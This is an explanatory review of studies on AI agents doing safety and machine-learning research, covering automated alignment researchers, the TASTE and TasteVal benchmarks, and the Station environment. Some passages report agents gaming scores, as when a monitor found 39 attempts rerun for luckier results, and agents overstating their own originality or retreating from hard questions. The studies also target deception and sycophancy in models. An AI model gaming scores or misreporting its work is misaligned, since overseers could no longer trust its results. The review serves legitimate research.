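Citations and agreement with later papers show what a field took up. Another test is to ask experienced researchers which of two proposals is better before anyone does the work. This test is hard to apply in AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm, because much of the field's research can't be scored automatically. For example, no program can check a forecast of how a future model might deceive its developers the way it can time an algorithm. AI agents are already doing safety research where scores do exist.

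### Failures that benchmarks already measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, and received a score from a separate program.

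On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

(new result − old result) / (1 − old result).

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any one share is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving scores on some benchmarks and ignoring another.

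The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while proposals from six safety researchers closed 20% on average. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. In a further test, 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own approach.

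People chose the problems and let the agents choose the methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's first reason for studying these failures is that public benchmarks can measure success on them, unlike on tasks such as supervising a model that is more capable than its supervisors. They also used a rule that resembles a learnability filter, matching a model with a failure only if the model's starting score on every benchmark was between 0.05 and 0.9. A score near zero might mean that the model lacked some ability, and a score near the top left little to improve.

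The chosen problems can still be important. Deception and sycophancy have benchmarks because people worried about them and measured them. But this choice puts other problems at a disadvantage. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that some failures are too new or too rare to have benchmarks, so the agents would have no score to improve. Others may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make each experiment slow. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks and agents search for methods.

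Even in this project, the scoring affected what the agents protected. Anthropic reports that the methods did not degrade the models' general capabilities, but the full results show that accuracy at following precise instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. The methods still passed because the test was too small to reject a method for a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. A monitor also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

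### Building a test from researchers' preferences

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, built a benchmark for a part of safety research that had none, judging which of two proposals is better. They proceeded as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 read 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship, and worked out questions that might have prompted them. With some additions and after filtering, this gave 45 questions.
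2. The model wrote 80 new proposals for each question. A selection process kept three of them, favouring those most like the human-written ones.
3. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (the level of an experienced full-time researcher). Four researchers judged each question's proposals and reported how confident they were.
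4. The four split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and each researcher then revised their own scores.
5. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals if one researcher had scored both with strong confidence after the discussion and the scores differed by at least two points. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs.

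This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Baig and colleagues checked the answers against the scores of the two researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Preferences | Agreement with the other pair of researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
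| The final 92 pairs | 77% |

Before they talked, the researchers agreed barely more often than chance. After they talked, agreement improved only among the judgements they still felt sure of. Simply averaging the scores of two discussion partners gave 57%, so the confident researchers seem to have learned something from talking.

The 77% agreement is a rough estimate. Most of the final pairs combine proposals for different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both, so Baig and colleagues used one researcher's score for the first proposal and another's for the second. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both. But four proposals appear ten times each, and without them agreement falls to about 70%.

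The correct answers also come from very few people. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92, and three together supplied 79. Doing well on TASTE therefore largely means predicting what those three people would prefer.

### How the models did

Baig and colleagues asked 19 models to predict the preference of the researcher who had supplied the answer. The table shows some of the results. The overall score is the average across two versions of the test, one that showed the original questions and one that hid them. The other columns cover only the version that showed the questions.

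| | Overall (92 pairs) | Different questions (74) | Same question (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (estimate) | 77% | 76% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 47% | 22% |

With only 92 pairs, each overall score has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the repeated proposals make the uncertainty larger. Even on its own, Fable 5's 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the best of 19 models guessing independently would typically score about 60% too. The ranking of the models therefore means little, but the gap between all of them and the researchers is probably real.

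Fable 5's 69% on proposals for different questions is harder to explain as luck, but it is the higher of the model's two scores on those pairs. The model scored 61% when Baig and colleagues hid the questions.

The models' poor results on proposals for the same question are more likely due to not following instructions than to poor taste. Both the researchers and the models were told to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often chose the proposal that answered it better. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by 17 points on average, though this is also uncertain because there were only 18 pairs.

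Results also changed with how much the models reasoned and what Baig and colleagues asked them to do. Fable 5 scored 48% with little reasoning and 60% with the most. Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict the researcher's opinion and 62% when asked for its own. The researchers had the advantage of a discussion with a colleague before giving their final scores, while each model judged alone. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model is worse than a researcher working alone. Before any filtering, the preferences of researchers working alone agreed with other people's only 53% of the time.

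### Expert agreement as a limit on a reward

A judge trained on such preferences could reward a proposer, much as a citation-based judge can. Expert preferences avoid some faults of citations because they don't depend on a paper's later popularity. But an engineer would need to check whether the judge was right, and could do so only against more preferences of the same kind.

A simple model shows how much those preferences can reveal. Suppose that one proposal in every pair really is better, and that each researcher picks it with probability a, independently of the others. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

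A = a² + (1 − a)².

If A is 0.77, then a is about 0.87. A perfect judge would match a researcher's answers only 87% of the time, and its other choices would be counted as mistakes. A judge that scored 95% would have learned to reproduce some of the researcher's errors. If A were 0.53, as it was before discussion and filtering, a perfect judge would score only 62% and would be hard to tell from a mediocre one.

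Other research on proposals has also found limited agreement between experts. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) notes that grant reviewers typically agree only weakly or moderately in every discipline and country, and attributes this more to the nature of the judgement than to incompetence. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) reports that experts' agreement on the novelty of 98 research ideas was 0.236, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper treats agreement between experts as a ceiling on how well a model can match any one of them.

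Under the simple model, though, a good judge can agree with a researcher more often than two researchers agree with each other, because the judge makes fewer errors. Comparing the judge with a group's combined opinion also helps, because averaging cancels some individual mistakes. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) reports that a model's scores for how fully answers covered a subject matched the experts' consensus at 0.86, compared with 0.74 for the experts themselves. With the value of a above, the majority of three researchers would be right 95% of the time. An engineer could therefore check a judge that is more accurate than a single researcher by paying for more opinions.

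More opinions help only if the researchers make different mistakes. If they all undervalue a neglected subject, a larger panel from the same community will make the wrong answer look more certain. The model also doesn't apply when researchers disagree about values, such as how much weight to give importance, because there may be no correct answer for averaging to find. Baig and colleagues used Fable 5 to classify 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions. About 17% arose because someone had misread a proposal, which conversation can correct. But 21% arose because the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and another 23% because they had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work.

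Filtering mostly avoids these problems by leaving out many of the difficult cases. Four researchers judging three pairs for each of 45 questions could express about 540 preferences, but only 19 met the conditions for confidence and score difference. Nearly three-quarters of all scores were 2 or 3, so a difference of two points was unusual. The filter removes close calls and subjects on which a researcher felt unsure, and these probably include a disproportionate share of unfamiliar ideas. A judge could do well on the remaining pairs and still be useless for comparing two promising proposals or recognising an unusual one.

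Wider differences between proposals may also explain why models sometimes look like better judges than they do on TASTE. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 proposals from nine systems, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The three best model judges' scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. *IdeaScientist* concludes that models are a reasonable substitute for experts. That may be true for telling a good system from a bad one, but TASTE's proposals all came from one system, which had already discarded most of its ideas.

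Even a judge that predicted researchers' judgments perfectly would not necessarily reward importance. The instructions for TASTE asked researchers to imagine choosing projects for two fellows with four months and a limited computing budget. Researchers were normally supposed to average two scores to get the overall score, one for the problem and its expected results and one for the method. A proposal that gets 5 for its problem and 1 for its method averages 3, the same as one that gets 3 for both. A proposer rewarded with this score could raise it by improving the method without finding a more important problem.

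Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable and which was more novel. They then correlated these answers with the models' overall preferences and with the researchers'.

| Quality, as the models judged it | Correlation with the model's preference | Correlation with the researchers' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
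| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models preferred proposals they rated as important, but those ratings had little relation to the researchers' choices. The models may judge importance badly, or the researchers may have cared more about other qualities. We can't tell which, because the researchers never scored importance separately. The negative correlations for tractability suggest that these researchers weren't simply rewarding easy work, which is mildly reassuring. However, all the proposals were meant to be feasible in a short fellowship, so the test didn't include the most ambitious ideas.

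### When agents rank their own experiments

TASTE compares proposals that nobody carries out. In *RTASTE*, Kanke (2026) had six models read seven recent papers on language processing and propose small experiments that might show whether a larger study was worthwhile. Each model worked both alone and as a team of several copies, proposing five experiments per paper in each setup. The model or team set a threshold for each experiment's result, predicted whether the result would pass it, and ranked the five experiments. Another agent then tried to run all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three models judged the results.

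The judges considered 194 experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. Of all completed experiments, about 66% built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. For one paper about faster text generation, all eight runs of the four larger models first proposed the same check of the same argument. These agents leaned toward incremental questions without a learnability reward, so removing such a reward wouldn't be enough to make a system ambitious.

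The agents' rankings added little to the order in which they had written the experiments down. An agent's first choice was the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but the experiment it had written down first did about as well (a difference of 3 points, 95% confidence interval −8 to 15). Agents tended to write obvious experiments first. They also preferred experiments that were likely to pass. First choices met their thresholds 47% of the time, compared with 29% for last choices.

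Rewarding a proposer for passing the threshold would teach it to set low thresholds. Four runs tested whether a model's own errors harm its output more than random errors of the same size. Reviewers read all four results as support for the idea, but the three runs with a threshold of 5 percentage points passed and the one with a threshold of 8 failed.

Using a model as the judge might make the proposals even more conservative. When Kanke asked fresh copies of the six models to rank the proposals, their first choices were less likely than random picks to be non-obvious experiments that went beyond the paper. This evidence is tentative because models supplied all the labels, including "non-obvious". The three judges that rated the experiments' value had also seen the results, and tended to favour experiments that passed.

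Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, used human choices instead. They showed models the goal and results of projects from 19 machine-learning papers, along with two possible next steps, one recommended by the paper's authors and one from a similar paper. As in the test of Scientific Judge, a choice counted only if the model made it in both orders, so random choices would agree with the authors 25% of the time. Eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, agreed with the authors on 45.0% to 67.5% of the 80 pairs. In a small trial, people chose the authors' suggestion in 61.1% of their answers, but they saw each pair only once, so chance for them was 50%.

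Trehan and Chopra don't regard the authors' suggestion as correct, and the other option may sometimes have been the better project. Their data also give a good reason not to use agreement with authors as a reward. In 64 of the 80 pairs, the authors' suggestion was closer in wording and meaning to the project description. A rule that always chose the closer option would have scored 80%, more than any of the models, without assessing whether either project was worth doing.

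### Designing experiments for a problem that someone else chose

Models do much better when the problem and its score are fixed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret results, but measures only the last two. It has eight machine-learning tasks, each with a clear score. The model being tested decides which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent carries them out, so programming skill should matter less. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and their best attempt set the standard.

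The main measure is how much computing time a model needs to match that standard. If an expert needs 40 hours on a graphics processor to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' about every 14.6 months.

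Skill at designing experiments may develop separately from skill at judging proposals. On four of these tasks, Opus 5 used compute about as efficiently as the best experts, with a multiplier of 1.12, but it performed at chance on TASTE's main test. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to settle the question, and Opus 5's score of 62% when giving its own opinion weakens the contrast.

The progress on experiments also didn't depend on new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5 classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Most adjusted or combined known methods, and none had a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the tasks may not have required invention.

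Jaffe and Sherburn also made versions of four tasks in which the model knew the goal but not how its work would be scored. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057, although with so few tasks neither drop is statistically significant. In almost every run, both models built their own tests of progress. Opus 5 often looked for public data similar to what it expected the hidden test to contain, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data and often got misleading results. The models therefore had to choose their own measures of progress toward a goal that people had set.

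## Station: what research agents choose when no score guides them

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) went further than TasteVal by giving agents only a broad research question, with no score, and letting them decide what to investigate. As in Kanke's experiments, nothing rewarded the agents for picking problems they could solve.

### A simulated research community

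Station is a software environment that imitates a small scientific community. Each run starts with six agents, three running Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Claude Opus 4.8 and one GPT-5.5. A run lasts 300 steps, and at each step every agent reads what is new and responds. The agents run experiments through a coding assistant, write to each other, and publish papers in an internal archive after another model reviews them. They can't search the web. An agent leaves after at most 150 steps, and a successor can inherit its notes. At the end, a separate agent combines the findings into a report of about 8,000 words.

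Du and Chung expected agents without a score to pursue easier questions and then justify them as important, which they describe as a form of the streetlight effect. They added two rules to counter this.

The first creates a supervisor, a GPT agent that has published a paper and stops doing its own research when it takes the role. Each of the other agents sends it a proposal, explains why a serious human researcher would care about the topic, and commits to that topic for at least 60 steps. The supervisor may not suggest topics and is instructed to refuse almost every request to change direction early.

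The second rule makes each agent review its own work every 50 steps from the viewpoint of a human expert in the field. GPT-5.5 writes these reviews whichever model the agent normally uses, because Du and Chung had found that it judged the value of research more neutrally. Some of the prompts warn against habits the researchers had seen in earlier agents, such as building endless diagnostic tools or proving at length that an unpromising method doesn't work. Like the Guide's rubric in Self-Guided Self-Play, these prompts let a model apply what people had already noticed, but the agent receives the result as advice rather than as a reward.

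### What the agents recovered

Du and Chung took three research questions from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had selected for talks. The first is whether a program that learned a box-pushing puzzle by trial and error makes plans, although nobody built planning into it. The second is whether a few patterns can account for a language model's outputs in many contexts. The third is how recurrent networks, which process inputs one at a time and keep a running memory, represent how long ago something happened.

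The agents received the question and the materials for experiments, but not the paper. Before the runs, Du and Chung divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts. GPT-5.5 checked which of these parts the final reports stated and supported with evidence. For the planning task, it agreed with one of the original paper's authors on 64 of 66 sampled judgements.

Station recovered 62.7% of the findings on average. Two other systems had at least as much time for experiments. Codex Multiagent-v2, in which a lead agent delegates work to others, recovered 15.4%. AI Scientist-v2, which searches a tree of possible experiments, recovered 14.4% to 20.6%, depending on the model. Some of the models' training data may have included the original papers, but the other systems used the same models, so memorization alone can't explain Station's lead.

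| Task | Kind of finding | Recovered by Station |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Where plans appear in the program's internal activity | 99.1% |
| Planning | How the program builds and revises plans | 63.9% |
| Planning | How altering that activity changes its plans | 60.5% |
| Language-model outputs | That a few patterns account for most of them | 100% |
| Language-model outputs | Which relationships between contexts carry over to new text | 92.6% |
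| Language-model outputs | How to use those relationships to predict or generate text | 18.5% |
| Memory | How simple networks gradually forget | 60.5% |
| Memory | How more complex networks suddenly forget | 7.4% |
| Memory | How networks trade the amount they remember against time | 53.7% |

In the first two tasks, the agents usually made the initial observation but often missed what followed from it. For example, an agent has to find where the puzzle program represents its plans before it can change them. The agents also never discovered that the program plans forward from the boxes and backward from their targets at the same time.

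In the memory task, which came with no score, many agents tried to make the networks remember better instead of explaining how they forget. Du and Chung consider this arguably the easier direction, because memory performance gives the agents a number to improve.

### Preference or lack of ability

An agent that misses a finding may have tried to answer the question and failed, rather than avoided it. Suppose three findings build on each other and an agent succeeds at each stage 80% of the time. It will reach the first finding in 80% of runs, the second in 64% and the third in 51%, even if it has no preference for easy questions.

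The agents' proposals are better evidence of preference, because they come before any success or failure. Du and Chung asked one of the planning paper's authors to rate 24 proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings. The author scored 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5, commenting that they focused on minor details that would reveal little about the main question.

This is a clear judgment from someone who knows the subject, but it is only one person's. Du and Chung identify the rater only as one of the paper's authors, who include Chung. The sample also left out every proposal that overlapped with the published findings, so the 75% doesn't apply to all the agents' work. The author rated no proposals by people for comparison, and researchers' discarded ideas might fare just as badly.

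The models had also been trained extensively before they entered Station. If their developers chose training problems by solve rate, that training could have caused some of the agents' preference for easy questions. The experiment therefore shows only that agents can prefer easy questions when they aren't currently earning a learnability reward.

Agents may also start with ambitious questions and retreat from them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But both agents abandoned their most ambitious targets within ten hours, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One rejected six approaches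 in 14 hours, with 110 hours left before its original deadline, and then wrote a paper arguing that what it had been looking for didn't exist. The human authors rejected both agents' papers, and one observed that an agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

On this account, the agents tried the most ambitious idea first, gave it a weak test, and moved to a safer one when it failed. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and the agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing. But another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same problems. The agents also had time and money left, so a larger budget alone probably wouldn't have kept them on the harder questions.

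### How rules and instructions change the questions

Station's supervisor is meant to prevent this kind of retreat. To test the two added rules, Du and Chung removed both and ran the planning task three more times. Recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, a loss of about two of the eleven findings. The drop was especially large for findings about altering the program's plans. Without the rules, agents kept looking for information inside the program and were less likely to use what they had found.

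In one normal run, an agent was studying how the program tracked walls and corridors, which had little to do with planning. A review of its work led it to apply the same method to movable boxes, whose positions affect the plan.

This is fairly good evidence that an agent's working rules affect which questions it pursues. We can't tell which rule mattered more, because Du and Chung removed them together. The behavioural evidence is weaker. Projects lasted 67.0 steps on average with the rules and 55.5 without them, but we would expect a rule that demands 60 steps to lengthen projects. Agents deepened or checked their existing work after 71.7% of the reviews, but we have no figure for how often they would have done so without a review.

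Station had recovered 61.2% of the findings across the three tasks after 100 steps. The remaining 200 steps added only 1.5 points, less than the uncertainty in either recovery rate. The agents may have made other discoveries in that time, but their other proposals received low ratings, so those discoveries may not have been valuable.

Even a sentence or two of instructions may change the subjects an agent proposes. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, had an agent write its own candidate questions, choose one, and carry out the study. The instructions for early runs set the field as computer science. In one of those runs, seven of the agent's 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or duplicate data, which are similar to the limits the run imposed on the agent itself. Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems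 and open data. In the next run, 14 of 15 candidates were about societal problems. The shift is large enough to take seriously, although this wasn't a controlled test because other instructions changed too.

These changes can direct an agent toward a subject or keep it there, but they don't measure importance. Station's supervisor holds agents to a trivial proposal as strictly as to a valuable one, if both meet the formal requirements. The reviews do cover importance, but a language model judges it by predicting what a human expert would think. TASTE's results give little reason to trust that judgement when proposals are close in quality.

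### Problems that produce numbers

In the position paper *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht and colleagues blame a broader habit, the McNamara fallacy, in which people measure what is easy to measure, ignore the rest, and come to treat it as unimportant or nonexistent. AI systems need numbers to optimise and large amounts of data, so researchers who want to use them tend to choose problems that supply both. Bisht and colleagues call this technology-push, which means starting with a tool and looking for a use for it instead of starting with a need.

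Their main example is the search for a solid electrolyte, the material that carries ions between the two ends of a solid-state battery. A generative model called MatterGen can propose materials with a specified property, such as high ionic conductivity. But a useful electrolyte must also remain stable where it touches the electrodes, and manufacturers must be able to produce it in large quantities. If researchers ask for conductivity when manufacturing is the real obstacle, the model can propose highly conductive materials without bringing a working battery closer.

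The example clearly distinguishes a good score from a useful result, but it doesn't show how often researchers choose the wrong property. The system in the example also doesn't choose its own problem. For evidence about actual choices, Bisht and colleagues rely on Hao and colleagues' finding that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics, which mostly reflects human decisions.

Fujimura's final five runs come closer to a test with agents. The agent chose questions by adding its own scores for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability. Feasibility counted only as a minimum, so an easy question had no advantage over a merely feasible one. No run had access to the others, yet four of the five studies used the same kind of public satellite data. The agent had few options, because the instructions also required a recent technology with public outputs and public data to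 check the answers. In one run, the agent dropped its second-highest-scoring question, about whether software preserves faint bird calls, because it couldn't obtain the model it needed.

The resulting papers also measured what was available rather than the problems that had motivated them. One paper, about mapping small wetlands, tested whether its map agreed with an official inventory, not whether it was ecologically complete. AI reviewers gave the five papers average scores of 2.2 to 3.0 out of 5 for novelty and 2.0 to 2.6 for generality. People haven't rated the papers yet, but the runs suggest that asking an agent for impact isn't enough when another rule limits it to questions with ready-made answers.

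Using several models may not widen the choice much either. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models for new hypotheses based on 50 materials-science papers. Ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct ones by the Vendi score, and ten from different models amounted to 3.6. This is a problem for Station, which relies partly on a mixture of models to provide different judgements of what matters.

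Agents also tend to stay close to known methods when they do have a score. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents improve the training procedures for two small language models and an image classifier. Over 1,197 trials, the agents reduced the first language model's error measure by 0.81%, raised the second's benchmark score by 38.7%, and cut the classifier's training time by 4.59%. They did this mainly by combining and adapting known techniques. Only 157 trials (13.1%) counted as architecture work under a strict definition, although agents working on other parts sometimes rewrote substantial pieces of the program.

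Familiar techniques can still be very useful. The largest single improvement in the second language model came after one agent switched to a faster existing method for part of the calculation and another used the saved time to train on more data. Ning and colleagues note that the agents invented nothing as new as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, but hardly any human research is that new either. As with the automated alignment researchers, people had chosen the problems and the scores, so the study is better evidence of how agents search for answers than of which questions they would ask.

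Ning and colleagues show how much later work depends on access to earlier results. When they hid the record of previous trials, agents found three improvements in 200 trials, compared with 16 when the record was visible.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a similar narrowing. Agents began with varied ideas, then settled into adjusting settings and combining models once they found something that worked. They also overestimated their originality. Claude Code repeatedly presented a long-established way of adjusting the learning rate as a creative breakthrough. A proposer rewarded for how novel it rates its own ideas could therefore receive a high reward for standard practice.

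### When people reach the same results

The strongest reply to this pessimism is that Station's agents also made discoveries that people thought worth publishing. Du and Chung gave them two open questions with no source paper to recover. One was about subliminal learning, in which a language model acquires a trait, such as a preference for cats, by training on number sequences written by another model that has the trait.

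The second model learns through an adapter, a small set of additional parameters. The agents found that the trait transferred best with adapters of intermediate size, and that a few directions within the adapter accounted for most of the effect. Nief and colleagues reported both findings in a paper released after the models' training data ended. The agents then found that placing adapters only on the early layers improved the transfer. The second model named cats 30.2% of the time with this setup, compared with 4.4% with a large adapter on every layer, which was slightly less than before training. Du and Chung confirmed the improvement with four other animals and believe the finding is new.

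The other question was why models that interpret images sometimes describe things that aren't there. The agents found that halving the output of one component in the last two layers raised a model's correct answers from 28 to 35 out of 40. A paper by Guo and colleagues, also released after the models' training cutoff, used a similar idea. On 1,000 other examples, the same model improved by only 0.8 percentage points, but a different model improved by 12.7.

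These results are good evidence that agents can find questions that interest researchers, even without a score or access to the later papers. But the instructions for the first task helped the agents by suggesting several general directions, including how sensitive the effect was to training settings, and adapter size is one of those settings. Du and Chung then searched the agents' work by hand for promising findings, so we can't tell from these successes how much of the rest was worthwhile.

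Agreement with later research doesn't prove importance either. Feng found in a follow-up that the advantage of intermediate adapters disappears with enough data and a suitable learning rate for each size. The agents and the human researchers both noticed a real pattern, but it depended on how they set up the training.

Another reply is that human scientists are biased and cautious too. Bisht and colleagues accept this, but argue that AI systems should be compared with a scientific community, whose members can criticise a result or try to repeat it. Consulting more AI systems may provide less correction if they all favour the same ideas. Bisht and colleagues are mainly concerned with natural science, and don't dispute claims of autonomous discovery in mathematics, where a proof assistant can check a result within seconds.

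Newer models may also choose differently from those in Station. In Kanke's experiments, reviewers judged about 60% of the proposals from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol to be non-obvious and to go beyond the original paper, compared with about 13% of those from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. So not all current models strongly prefer obvious next steps. But the same reviewers recommended a larger study more often for the Claude models' experiments, so the less obvious questions weren't necessarily the most worth pursuing.
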